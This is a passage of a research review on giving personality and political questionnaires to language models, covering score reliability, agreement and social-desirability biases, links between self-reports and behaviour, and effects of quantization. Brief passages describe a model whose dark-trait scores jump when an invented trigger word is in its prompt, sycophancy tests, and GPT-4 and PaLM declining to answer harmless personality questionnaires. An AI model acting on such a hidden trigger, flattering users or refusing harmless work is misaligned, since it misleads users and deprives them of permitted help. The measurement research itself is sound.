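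When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers varied more between runs, even though many of the models gave the chosen answer a higher probability. This experiment used a temperature of 0.6, so each run could sample a different argument and reach a different conclusion. A wide answer margin therefore does not guarantee the same answer in another run or to another wording of the question.

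Tosato and colleagues tested whether the answers were unstable because many statements make little sense for a computer program. They rewrote the questionnaires, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers varied about as much as before. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. However, they measured only questionnaire answers, which they acknowledge may not reflect how a model behaves.

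Other studies find more stability. Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability when they varied the items and prompts. *PTCBENCH* (2026) repeated a personality test five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation, but *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports large changes on retesting. The studies disagree partly because they count different things as a repeat. Models often give nearly the same score when the prompt is identical, but a new wording or order can change it.

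A study of quantization should therefore use several wordings and orders, and give exactly the same prompts to the original model and the quantized copy. If it uses a single prompt, a difference above the noise floor shows only that quantization changed the answers to that prompt. Another wording might show no change, or a change in the opposite direction.

### Scores during a conversation

*PTCBENCH* also described places and events in the prompt before giving the test, which changed the scores. The effect was limited in ordinary models but large in some systems that combine several model instances as agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, while CAMEL's generally fell by about 4 to 6. A personality questionnaire asks what someone is like in general, so the setting should have little influence on the answers, even though people also act differently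 in different places.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a questionnaire about eating disorder symptoms. In five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 percent of their average across 50 separate conversations. In 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Because the simulated patients were based on published cases, their scores could be compared with correct ones, which few personality studies have. Although highly repeatable, the scores were higher than those of the published cases, and in four of five models they rose further over nine exchanges of neutral conversation.

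A questionnaire score can also stay nearly the same while the behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) compared models' self-reports with observers' ratings of the personality the models showed in conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of models with strongly described personas rose by only 0.2 points, while the observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

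### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They measure this tendency by first converting the answer to each reverse-worded item to 6 minus the answer, so that a high number always means more of the trait. The agree bias is then

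average score on directly worded items − average converted score on reverse-worded items

Some invented answers to these two statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), show what the measure adds:

| Respondent | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Second answer, converted | Extraversion score | Agree bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent extravert | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
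| Neutral on both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agrees with both | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Strongly agrees with both | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last three respondents all get an extraversion score of 3, though two of them contradicted themselves. Only the agree bias distinguishes those two from the neutral respondent.

In people, the average agree bias is close to zero. Sühr and colleagues measured 0.6 for GPT-4 and up to 1.5 for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 values would be very unlikely in a person. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89 percent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

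If a model shifts every answer by *a* points towards agreement, its score on direct items rises by *a* and its converted score on reverse-worded items falls by *a*, so the agree bias is 2*a*. A bias of 1.5 therefore means a shift of 0.75 points per answer. On a scale with equal numbers of direct and reverse-worded items, the shifts cancel out. With eight direct items and four reverse-worded ones, the shifts raise the trait score by 0.75 × (8 − 4) / 12 = 0.25 points.

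On an unbalanced test such as the 60-statement MBTI-style one, a quantized copy could therefore appear to have changed personality when it had only become more inclined to agree. Researchers can check for this by reporting each copy's agree bias next to its trait scores.

A model may agree with two opposite statements because it has a habit of agreeing or because it misreads negative wording. Kao and Volkova (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, told Llama 3.2 that it was high in agreeableness and had it complete a 50-item test 100 times. In 83 runs, it gave a neutral or agreeing answer to "Feel little concern for others". Either a habit of agreeing or a misreading of "little" could produce that result.

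The wording of the test can also create the bias. According to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), one earlier study made its questions yes-or-no by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", which influence people's answers too. The bias does not appear in every format. In the long-context tests by Mekala and colleagues, described in the section on benchmarks, all the models answered "false" more often than "true".

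### Giving the socially approved answer

People taking a personality test often present themselves as kinder, calmer or more diligent than they are, which psychologists call social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this bias with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They varied how many statements a model saw at once, because a longer list makes a personality test easier to recognise.

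With more statements, the models' scores moved towards the socially approved end of each trait. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. GPT-4's shift would take an average person to about the 88th percentile. Salecha and colleagues also found that the bias appeared stronger in more recent models.

Tosato and colleagues found a related pattern in which larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, manipulative, narcissistic and callous. Their scores often lay outside the usual human range. Such extreme scores might also make larger models look more reliable than they are, because answers already at the end of a scale have little room to vary.

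Developers train chat models to be helpful and polite, so a high agreeableness score could be accurate as well as flattering. Salecha and colleagues' result is evidence against treating the scores as accurate, because the same model's scores changed when only the number of visible statements was different. The result shows that scores are inflated in some conditions, but determining whether the models have the trait requires evidence about their behaviour.

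Models can give the socially approved answer even when they are assigned a personality that contradicts it. Kao and Volkova told six models that they had low agreeableness and checked whether they agreed that they "insult people". In 77 to 100 percent of runs, Gemma 2, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Mistral NeMo did not agree, while GPT-4o Mini nearly always agreed. Claude 3 Haiku scored 3.39 out of 5 for agreeableness under this instruction, above the middle of the scale. Safety training could explain this. Gupta and colleagues wanted to include GPT-4 and Google's PaLM in their study, but both declined to answer personality questionnaires.

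### Whether the items form traits

The Big Five are groups of descriptions that tend to go together in people, and factor analysis is the statistical method used to find such groups. If questionnaire items do not group the same way in language models, an "extraversion" score may combine answers that have little to do with each other.

Factor analysis requires answers from respondents who differ, and one model under greedy decoding is only one respondent. To get this variation, Sühr and colleagues prompted models to simulate different personality types. The answers did not separate clearly into the five independent factors found in people.

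A different analysis, in *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), gives more favourable results. It compared six small base models, which had learned only to continue text, with versions of them that developers had further trained to follow instructions. It used a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. In people, self-regulation tends to rise with conscientiousness and fall with neuroticism.

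The instruction-trained models reproduced most of the expected links between personality traits and self-regulation. Their self-regulation scores rose with conscientiousness, openness, agreeableness and extraversion and fell with neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably linked to self-regulation. Further training also made the scores less variable on every scale except agreeableness.

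Social desirability alone could produce this coherent pattern. Whenever a prompt led a model to give more socially approved answers, its scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-regulation would rise and its neuroticism score would fall. The links between the scores would then reflect one general tendency instead of several related traits. Han and colleagues' analysis cannot rule this out.

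Researchers can validate a questionnaire on many different models instead of having one model play every respondent. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared five Big Five questionnaires for how well their content suits language models, then gave the most suitable one to 244 models from 49 families. With this many respondents, researchers can test whether the items capture real differences between models and whether the items group into the same factors as they do in people.

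### Comparing self-reports with behaviour

Han and colleagues then tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour. They used twelve instruction-trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and others ranging from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Each model answered the questionnaires and completed tasks that provided five measures of behaviour. It did this 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

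| Measure | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card costs points and ends the game. |
| Stereotyping | Assign words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. |
| Overconfidence | Answer factual questions, half of them with invented names added, and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. |
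| Consistency | Look at its own answer and rate its confidence again. |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma with yes or no, then answer again after the user argues for the opposite choice. |

For each pair of a trait and a task, Han and colleagues looked up what human research predicts, for example that extraverted people take more risks and that agreeable people give in to others more easily. They calculated for each model whether higher trait scores went with more or less of the behaviour. If the scores were unrelated to behaviour, about half of the relationships would match the direction predicted from human research by chance.

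About 24 percent of the relationships were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the same direction as in humans. Agreeableness matched the human pattern most often, in 62 percent of cases, and neuroticism least often, in 45 percent, but neither result differed reliably from chance. The match rate for each task was between 45 and 57 percent.

The largest models did somewhat better. Of the 28 pairs for which human research gives a clear prediction, smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction in 43 to 50 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 18 (64 percent), GPT-4o in 19 (68 percent) and the 235-billion-weight Qwen 3 in 23 (82 percent). Only the large Qwen 3 model did reliably better than chance.

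Pooling results across models can mislead. Han and colleagues found that runs with higher agreeableness scores were significantly more sycophantic among the six large models, as research on humans predicts, but significantly less sycophantic among the six small ones. When they combined all twelve models, the effect nearly disappeared.

Han and colleagues conclude that self-reports do not reliably predict behaviour. Their data support this for the relationships found in humans. But if scores and behaviour were entirely unrelated, only about 5 or 10 percent of results would have been significant, depending on the threshold, and 24 percent were. Either the scores were related to behaviour in ways that differ from model to model, or the analysis treated similar runs of the same model as more independent than they were. In both cases, one still cannot predict from a model's agreeableness score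 which way its behaviour will differ.

Han and colleagues also analysed each model separately, which made a negative result more likely. The scores had to predict differences between a model's own 27 runs, but instruction-trained models describe themselves in much the same way each time, so their scores vary little. Users are usually more interested in whether a model that reports more agreeableness is kinder than one that reports less, and twelve models is a small sample for answering that.

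Han and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem by changing the self-reports on purpose. They used three styles of prompt to assign the models an agreeable personality. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly under all three, but sycophancy changed only weakly and inconsistently. Assigning a personality with high self-regulation raised the self-regulation score, and raised conscientiousness even more, but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

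This is stronger evidence that a model's questionnaire answers can change without its behaviour changing, at least for these two tasks. But both tasks require a single word or number, which gives a model little room to show a personality. An agreeable model might also use warmer wording without changing its moral judgement. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so the results may not apply to them.

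### Evidence that self-descriptions carry information

The best-known defence of questionnaires is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues. They gave PaLM the tests under many assigned personas and assessed the results with standard statistics from psychology. According to Tosato and colleagues, the tests were about as reliable as they are for humans, but only with certain prompts. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that reliability also improved with size in Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, which was tested at 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

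Serapio-García and colleagues also had a model write social media posts under the same personas. A separate program inferred personality traits from the posts, and its estimates rose and fell with the questionnaire scores. The assigned personality therefore affected the model's free text as well as its questionnaire answers.

Gupta and colleagues object to using one model as a whole population. They compare it to asking one person to play many characters, having each character take the test and then declaring the test valid. The objection is easiest to see in Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether the items on a scale agree with each other:

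alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. Suppose a model answers two extraversion items. In the role of a shy person it answers 1 and 1, and in the role of an outgoing person it answers 5 and 5. Each item has a variance of 4, and the totals of 2 and 10 have a variance of 16. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 8/16) = 1, the highest possible value. The model has shown that it understands both roles, but the result contains no information about its default answers.

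The objection is convincing for a model's default answers but weaker when the model is assigned a personality. If a developer wants to know whether a model can portray an introvert consistently, the test should measure the role-play.

*MindShift* (2025) makes a similar case for the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire psychologists use in clinical assessment. In large instruction-trained Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, prompts meant to raise a score did so in 98 to 100 percent of cases, and prompts meant to lower it did so in 95 to 97 percent. The MMPI also checks for contradictory answers. Scales were consistent in models that passed this check, and *MindShift* considers the results from models that failed it untrustworthy.

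The contradiction check is useful because it identifies profiles that researchers should discard. The response to prompts is weaker evidence of validity, because Han and colleagues also moved self-reports in the intended direction and the behaviour in their tasks hardly changed. *MindShift*'s experiment therefore does not fully support its conclusion that the MMPI is a valid test for language models.

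Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it about that behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. Models trained to choose the riskier option later described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices according to random preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet in a flat. The models could then report these preferences with some accuracy. Tosato and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that self-reports are related to behaviour.

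These experiments avoid the main weakness of the personality studies, because the researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model and can check its description against it. They also answer one of Gupta and colleagues' doubts, which was whether a model's answers can reflect its own tendencies at all. But the questions closely match the trained behaviour, so a model's correct report that it takes risks in lotteries does not show that its rating of "I am the life of the party" predicts anything about its behaviour.

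Studies of how people perceive models' personalities have had mixed results. Kao and Volkova cite research in which human readers recognised assigned personalities in a model's writing, though less accurately once they knew an AI had written it. Kao and Volkova also cite a study in which chatbots' self-reported personalities often differed from the impressions of people who had talked to them.

### Scenario tests

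*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced a test called TRAIT, which replaces general statements with specific situations. It starts from the same 71 statements that Tosato and colleagues used, which cover the Big Five and three dark traits. GPT-4 expanded them into 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 per trait, using a large database of everyday situations. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks a high-trait response.

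A hypothetical question on agreeableness could describe a colleague who has missed a deadline and asks for help. In two of the answer options, the model would help in different ways, and in the other two it would refuse or complain. The model does not have to say whether it is "considerate and kind to almost everyone".

This design removes the agree–disagree scale, so a model cannot get a high score just by agreeing. The large number of questions also makes the score more precise. If a model picks the high response 70 percent of the time and its answers are independent, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with nine questions and 1.4 points with 1,000. The real gain is smaller, because each original statement is the source of more than a hundred questions on average, and the answers to those questions are probably related.

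A model may still favour certain letters or positions, so researchers have to vary the order of the options. The kind or responsible response is often easy to recognise, so social desirability can bias the answers. Choosing a response from a list also differs from producing one, so a model may select "offer to help" and then write a curt reply when a user asks for help.

The paper that introduced TRAIT contrasts self-assessment with tests that infer personality from behaviour. TRAIT lies between the two because its questions are about what a model would do in a specific situation. These questions are closer to everyday use than a general self-description, but they do not measure what the model actually does. To validate TRAIT for a particular purpose, researchers would need to compare its scores with the same models' behaviour in conversations and tasks that were not used to design the test.

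### What questionnaire scores can support

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets the same score each time it sees the same prompt | The score is repeatable for that prompt | The model would get this score with another wording, or has the trait |
| A model agrees with a statement and its opposite | It tends to agree or misreads negative wording | It is average on that trait |
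| A model scores very high on agreeableness | It chooses agreeable answers in this format | It treats users better than a lower-scoring model does |
| An assigned personality changes the scores | The model follows the instruction when it answers the questionnaire | It also follows the instruction in other tasks |
| A quantized copy's answers to identical prompts differ from the original's by more than the noise floor | Quantization changed the answers to those prompts | Quantization changed the model's conduct |
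| The original model and the quantized copy get the same scores | The test found no difference in those traits | The two models behave the same |

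## Personality questionnaires given to quantized models

The most direct test of whether quantization changes a model's questionnaire answers is to give the same questionnaire to the original model and its quantized copies. The main study of this kind is *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu and colleagues, August 2026). The first section used its prompt and scoring rule as examples.

The researchers tested six open chat models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights, two each from Meta (Llama 3.1), Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen 2.5). For each model, they downloaded the 16-bit original and three quantized copies that were already online: 4-bit AWQ, 4-bit GPTQ and a 2-bit copy. Each of the 24 versions answered the 60 statements once, under greedy decoding.

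La Cava and Tagarelli had earlier given the same 60 statements to unquantized models and sampled their written replies. ENFJ was the most common type in their results too, so greedy decoding alone does not explain why it is so common.

### Types before and after quantization

| Model | Original | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ |
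| Llama 3.1 70B | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ |
| Mistral 7B | ENFJ | ENTJ | ENFJ | ENFJ |
| Mistral Small 24B | ENTJ | ENTJ | ENTJ | ENFJ |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | ENTJ | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ | ENFJ |

Thirteen of the 18 quantized copies have the same type as their original model (9 of 12 at 4 bits and 4 of 6 at 2 bits). The other five switch between thinking (T) and feeling (F). Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization does not substantially alter the dominant type. They conjecture that ENFJ, which they associate with empathy, warmth and guidance, reflects the assistant manner that developers train into chat models.

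Thirteen matches out of 18 is less impressive than it would be if all 16 types were equally likely, because four of the six originals are ENFJs. Copies that came out as ENFJ every time would match in 12 cases, only one fewer. All the 2-bit copies are in fact ENFJs, so they match the four ENFJ originals but not the two ENTJs.

The table also gives little evidence of a difference between 4 and 2 bits. Types stayed the same in 75 percent of the 4-bit copies and 67 percent of the 2-bit copies, and if one more 2-bit copy had kept its type, the 2-bit share would have been higher. Fu and colleagues' evidence that 2-bit quantization is more disruptive comes mainly from prompts that assign a personality.

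All five changes involve the same letter, but this is at most weak evidence that quantization affects that letter more than the others. If quantization were equally likely to change any of the four letters, five independent changes would all involve the same one only about once in 256 times. However, the five changes come from just three models, and Qwen 2.5 14B accounts for three of them. Counting each model once, the chance is 1 in 16. A simpler explanation is that some of these models' totals for T and F were close to zero, where a small change is enough to swap the letter.

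A chat model that describes itself as helpful but unemotional could well produce such totals. It might agree that it empathizes easily with people whose experiences differ from its own, which counts towards F. It might also deny being sentimental and agree that it follows its head more than its heart, which both count towards T. This is a guess, because Fu and colleagues do not report the totals.

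### How the letters hide changes

Written as a formula, the scoring rule from the first section gives each pair of letters a total of

S = Σ yᵢ × s(oᵢ)

where s(oᵢ) is the score for the answer to statement i. The key yᵢ is +1 if agreement counts towards the first letter of the pair and −1 if it counts towards the second. For example, if a model answers "Partially Disagree" to a statement about avoiding phone calls, the answer's score is −1 and the key is −1, which adds +1 towards extraversion. Only the sign of the total decides the letter, and zero is a tie.

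The invented totals below, on the extraversion scale from −36 to +36, show how poorly the letter tracks the size of a change.

| Original's total | Copy's total | Change | Average per statement | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | +3 | −27 | from 2.50 to 0.25 | E in both |
| +2 | −1 | −3 | from 0.17 to −0.08 | E becomes I |

In the first row, the original model scores as strongly extraverted and the quantized copy scores close to neutral. A user would probably want to know about that difference, but the type stays the same. In the second row, the two models score almost the same, yet the type changes. One answer moving from "Generally Agree" to "Partially Disagree" could cause this, as could three answers each moving one step.

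Individual answers can also change without changing the total score, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the social bias scores that Hua and colleagues measured.

Greedy decoding adds another problem because it discards the model's probabilities for the answer options before scoring. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead score a political questionnaire by multiplying each option's score by the model's probability for that option and adding up the results. This gives the score the model would get on average if someone sampled its answers many times.

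In the first section's example, which uses invented scores, the original model gave "Generally Agree" a probability of 42 percent and "Partially Agree" 35 percent. In the quantized copy, these became 37 and 38 percent. Under greedy decoding, the score for this statement falls from 2 to 1, a drop twenty times as large as that in the probability-weighted score, which falls from 1.54 to 1.49.

Fu and colleagues computed the probabilities of all seven options but used them to study how the answer forms inside the network, not to score the questionnaire. If they had scored it with probability-weighted totals, their table could have shown how far each copy moved on each scale.

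Another limitation is that each model has only one answer sheet. Fu and colleagues report no repeated runs of the default questionnaire and no alternative wordings, so it is unknown how much the answers vary for reasons other than quantization. If a model's T/F total is +1, restarting the software could flip a couple of answers and change the model's type without any quantization.

### A respondent that always agrees

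A respondent who agrees with all 60 statements is classified as an ENFJ (see the first section), so a tendency to agree is another possible explanation for the many ENFJ results. The paper lists which pair of letters each statement belongs to, but not which of the two letters an "agree" answer counts towards. For most statements, this is obvious from the wording. The table uses the paper's numbering and sorts the 49 statements that count towards the type according to their plain meaning.

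| Pair | Agreement supports the first letter | Agreement supports the second letter | Count | Total if every answer is "Agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E or I | 1, 11, 16, 31, 36, 43, 53 | 6, 21, 26, 41, 51 | 7 to 5 | +6 |
| N or S | 2, 17, 19, 30, 37, 42, 57 | 12, 22, 32, 46, 52 | 7 to 5 | +6 |
| F or T | 3, 8, 18, 33, 47, 48, 54, 58 | 13, 23, 25, 28, 38 | 8 to 5 | +9 |
| J or P | 4, 7, 9, 24, 39, 44, 56 | 14, 29, 34, 49, 59 | 7 to 5 | +6 |

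The longer sides spell ENFJ, so any fixed answer on the agreeing side, even a lukewarm one, gives the most common result in the study:

| Same answer to every statement | E/I | N/S | F/T | J/P | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | +6 | +6 | +9 | +6 | ENFJ |
| Generally Agree | +4 | +4 | +6 | +4 | ENFJ |
| Partially Agree | +2 | +2 | +3 | +2 | ENFJ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | four ties |
| Partially Disagree | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2 | ISTP |
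| Disagree | −6 | −6 | −9 | −6 | ISTP |

This calculation does not appear in Fu and colleagues' paper. It depends on reading the statements' wording correctly, and a few statements are debatable. Statement 57, about being intrigued by controversial things, fits intuition only loosely, and statement 47, about being controlled by one's emotions, could as easily measure anxiety as feeling. Counting one statement the other way changes a total by 6 points. That would turn the result for E, N or J into a tie, but F would still be the result, with a total of +3.

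The calculation also does not show that any model agreed with everything. Fu and colleagues do not publish the individual answers, so their results neither confirm nor rule out a tendency to agree. Some of the results count against uniform agreement. Five of the 24 models came out as ENTJ, which no fixed answer produces, so those models must have given different answers to different statements. Several of the original models also changed type when the prompt assigned them one, so the wording of the prompt clearly affected their answers.

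Partial agreement is harder to rule out. Suppose a model's answers, judged on content alone, give a T/F total of −2, so its type has a T. If quantization moves every answer one step towards agreement, the total rises by 3 points to +1, and the T becomes an F. The totals for E, N and J also rise, but they were presumably already positive, so those letters stay the same. A slightly stronger tendency to agree would therefore change only the T to an F, as happened in four of the five cases. The AWQ copy of Mistral 7B instead went from F to T.

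Damage to the model could have the same effect. Suppose a copy loses track of some statements and answers "Agree" to those, while answering the others as the original did. If p is the share of answers it replaces, the T/F total will on average be

(1 − p) × original total + p × 9

If the original total was −6, the letter changes once the copy has replaced more than 40 percent of its answers. If it was −1, 10 percent is enough. Random answers would produce each of the 16 types about equally often, but all six 2-bit copies were ENFJs, so they were not answering at random.

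The order and labels of the answer options also make the results harder to interpret. "Agree" is both the first option and the one labelled A, so a model that tends to choose the first position, or the letter A, gives the same answers as one that tends to agree. Debevc and colleagues calculated the effect of such habits on the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10. In the standard order, "Strongly Disagree" comes first. A model that always chose the first option would score 0.0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social one, so it would look distinctly authoritarian regardless of the content of the statements.

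They correct for this by asking every question in four versions: the usual one, one with the answers in reverse order, one with the labels (such as A to D) reversed, and one with both reversed. Averaging the four versions cancels out any preference for a position or a label, so the model scores zero on both scales. On the MBTI-style test, a model that always picks the first option would be an ENFJ with the usual list and an ISTP with the reversed one, and its average total would be zero.

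Reversing the list of options does not remove a preference for agreeing, because a model with that preference tends to choose "Agree" wherever it appears. Debevc and colleagues point out that this preference can still move a model towards an edge of the compass. Their figures imply that it moves models towards the libertarian side. If a habit of choosing the first option averages out to zero on the social scale, always choosing "Strongly Agree" must score about −4.36. Most models in their study lean libertarian and left. A tendency to agree could account for some of the libertarian lean but not the left-wing lean, since giving the same answer to every question has no net effect on the economic scale.

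One could separate personality from agreement on the MBTI-style test by computing the agree bias described in the section on validation studies, or by adding reworded statements until both sides of every pair have the same number. With Fu and colleagues' data, it would take much less work to count how many of each model's 60 answers were A, B or C, which would show whether the quantized copies agreed more often than their originals.

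### Different methods behind the 2-bit results

Fu and colleagues' abstract describes the 2-bit settings as variants of AQLM. Their list of downloaded files gives a different picture.

| Model | 4-bit copy listed as GPTQ | 2-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | GPTQ | AQLM with PV-Tuning, one 16-bit code |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | listed as GPTQ, file name gives only "2bit" |
| Mistral Small 24B | AutoRound-GPTQ | listed as GPTQ, file name gives only "2bit" |
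| Qwen 2.5 14B and 72B | GPTQ | AutoRound-GPTQ |

Only the two Llama models have AQLM copies. Three of the files listed as GPTQ have AutoRound in their names. AutoRound is a separate method that learns whether to round each weight up or down. It can save its results in GPTQ's file format, so these three copies were probably quantized with AutoRound rather than GPTQ.

This makes the 2-bit column hard to interpret. Neither Llama model changed type at 2 bits, while two of the four other models did. AQLM may preserve answers better than the methods used for the others, or Llama models may tolerate quantization better. It is also possible that neither the method nor the model family matters, since the two models that changed were the two that had not started as ENFJs. The study doesn't include two different 2-bit copies of any model, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

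The difference between methods could be very large. In the perplexity tests described earlier, a 2-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 2 no longer worked, while the AQLM copy still did. A copy that can no longer write sensible text would still complete all 60 answers and receive a personality type, because the program simply picks the highest-scoring of seven letters for each answer.

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, AQLM copies of the same kind as the Llama copies judged most plain factual statements correctly, which suggests that the Llama copies could still read a statement and respond to it. Fu and colleagues report no comparable check, such as perplexity or accuracy, for the 2-bit copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. This is a reason for concern because, in their results, both copies came out as ENFJ whichever of the 16 types the prompt assigned, although their 16-bit originals did not.

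A fair test of 2-bit quantization would need GPTQ and AQLM copies of the same original, made with the same calibration data and checked to confirm that they still work before being given a questionnaire. The 4-bit columns come closer to this, because every model has an AWQ copy and one listed as GPTQ. Five of the six GPTQ copies kept their personality type, as did four of the six AWQ copies.

### Trait scores in very small models

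*Precision Shapes Personality*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, used trait scores instead of types. It tested five models at several levels of precision with TRAIT, the scenario test that covers the Big Five and three dark traits. The models all have fewer than a billion weights and are small enough to run on phones and similar devices.

The 4-bit format NF4 shifted the scores most, 8-bit integers shifted them less, and 16-bit formats kept them closest to the scores at the models' native precision. Extraversion, conscientiousness and narcissism changed most, while openness and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others) were more stable. The paper recommends that developers disclose and audit a model's precision wherever its personality matters.

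The abstract ranks the formats and traits but gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether a user would notice the largest shift. NF4 is the only 4-bit format named, so its ranking could reflect its bit width rather than a problem specific to NF4. Separating the two would require a comparison with another 4-bit method.

Model size must partly explain why this result seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that types mostly survive. Their smallest model has about ten times as many weights, and small models more often have nearly tied answer choices, which quantization can flip. The two kinds of score also respond differently to the same changes. A TRAIT score is the percentage of high-trait answers, so it can change without crossing a dividing line between types. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which also uses the test, calculates the percentage from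 well-formatted answers only.

Suppose an original model chooses the high-extraversion option in 700 of TRAIT's 1,000 extraversion questions. In the quantized copy, 100 of those answers switch to a low option and 20 others switch from low to high, so the score falls from 70 to 62 percent. This 8-point fall is much larger than the change of about 11 answers, or 1 point, that would be typical if each of the 120 switches were equally likely to go in either direction. A rule that classified every model above 50 percent as an extravert would still give both models the same label.

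A trait score can change without a change in personality, because the rule about well-formatted answers can change the score by itself. If the copy in this example fails to give a valid letter on 200 questions, and the original had chosen the high option on all of them, the score falls from 700 out of 1,000 (70 percent) to 500 out of 800 (62.5 percent), even though the remaining answers are the same.

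Confusion can have a similar effect. Two of the four options in each TRAIT question are high in the trait, so guessing gives a score of about 50 percent. If quantization makes a model guess on a fifth of the questions, every score moves a fifth of the way towards 50:

| Original score | Score after guessing on a fifth of the questions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | −6 |
| 55% | 54% | −1 |
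| 20% | 26% | +6 |

A quantized model that merely understood less would score closer to 50 percent on each trait. It would seem less conscientious if the original model scored high on conscientiousness, and more narcissistic if the original scored low on narcissism. Traits that started near 50 percent would look stable. This could explain why some traits shifted and others didn't in *Precision Shapes Personality*. A simple test would be to compare the size of each trait's shift with the original score's distance from 50 percent.

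*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, the paper that introduced TRAIT, provides independent evidence that ability affects scores on the test. It found significant correlations between some benchmark scores and agreeableness, conscientiousness, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Conscientiousness and narcissism are among the traits that quantization changed most, as expected if the small models had lost ability. But Machiavellianism was stable, and extraversion changed although it is not one of the four correlated traits, so loss of ability does not fully explain the results.

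For comparison, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports a very large shift on TRAIT. Its Combined Unsafe model scored low on all three dark traits by default, but all three scores rose to near the top of the scale when the system prompt contained an invented word that the model had learned. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness changed little. The paper reports each trait separately because an average over the Big Five would have combined rises with falls. Reporting traits separately also makes sense for quantized models, as does repeating the measurement in several variants. In that experiment, the variants agreed on the direction of change for every trait except openness.

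### A political questionnaire at three levels of precision

Debevc and colleagues included quantization in their study of the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, each with four answer options. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4.

The study gave each model 300 prompts at each precision, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the introductory text, and the answer options' labels and order. The average over these prompts depends much less on any one wording than the answers to a single prompt would. The study also repeated the test with five assigned political personas.

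Debevc and colleagues estimated how much each source of variation moved a model's position on the compass. Quantization had the smallest effect. The language, the phrasing of the instructions and the answer format all had a considerable influence. For the four largest models, the effect of quantization was still statistically significant on both scales, except for Qwen 3 32B on the social scale (p = 0.054). They warn against making much of this, because with so many measurements even trivial effects reach significance.

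Quantization can have a small average effect but larger effects under particular prompts. If 4-bit quantization moved a model to the left in English and to the right in Slovenian, the two shifts would cancel in the average. Debevc and colleagues chose their 300 combinations to measure each factor's separate effect, and they say the design cannot identify every interaction between factors. Anyone using a quantized model with one fixed prompt in one language would therefore still have to test that prompt.

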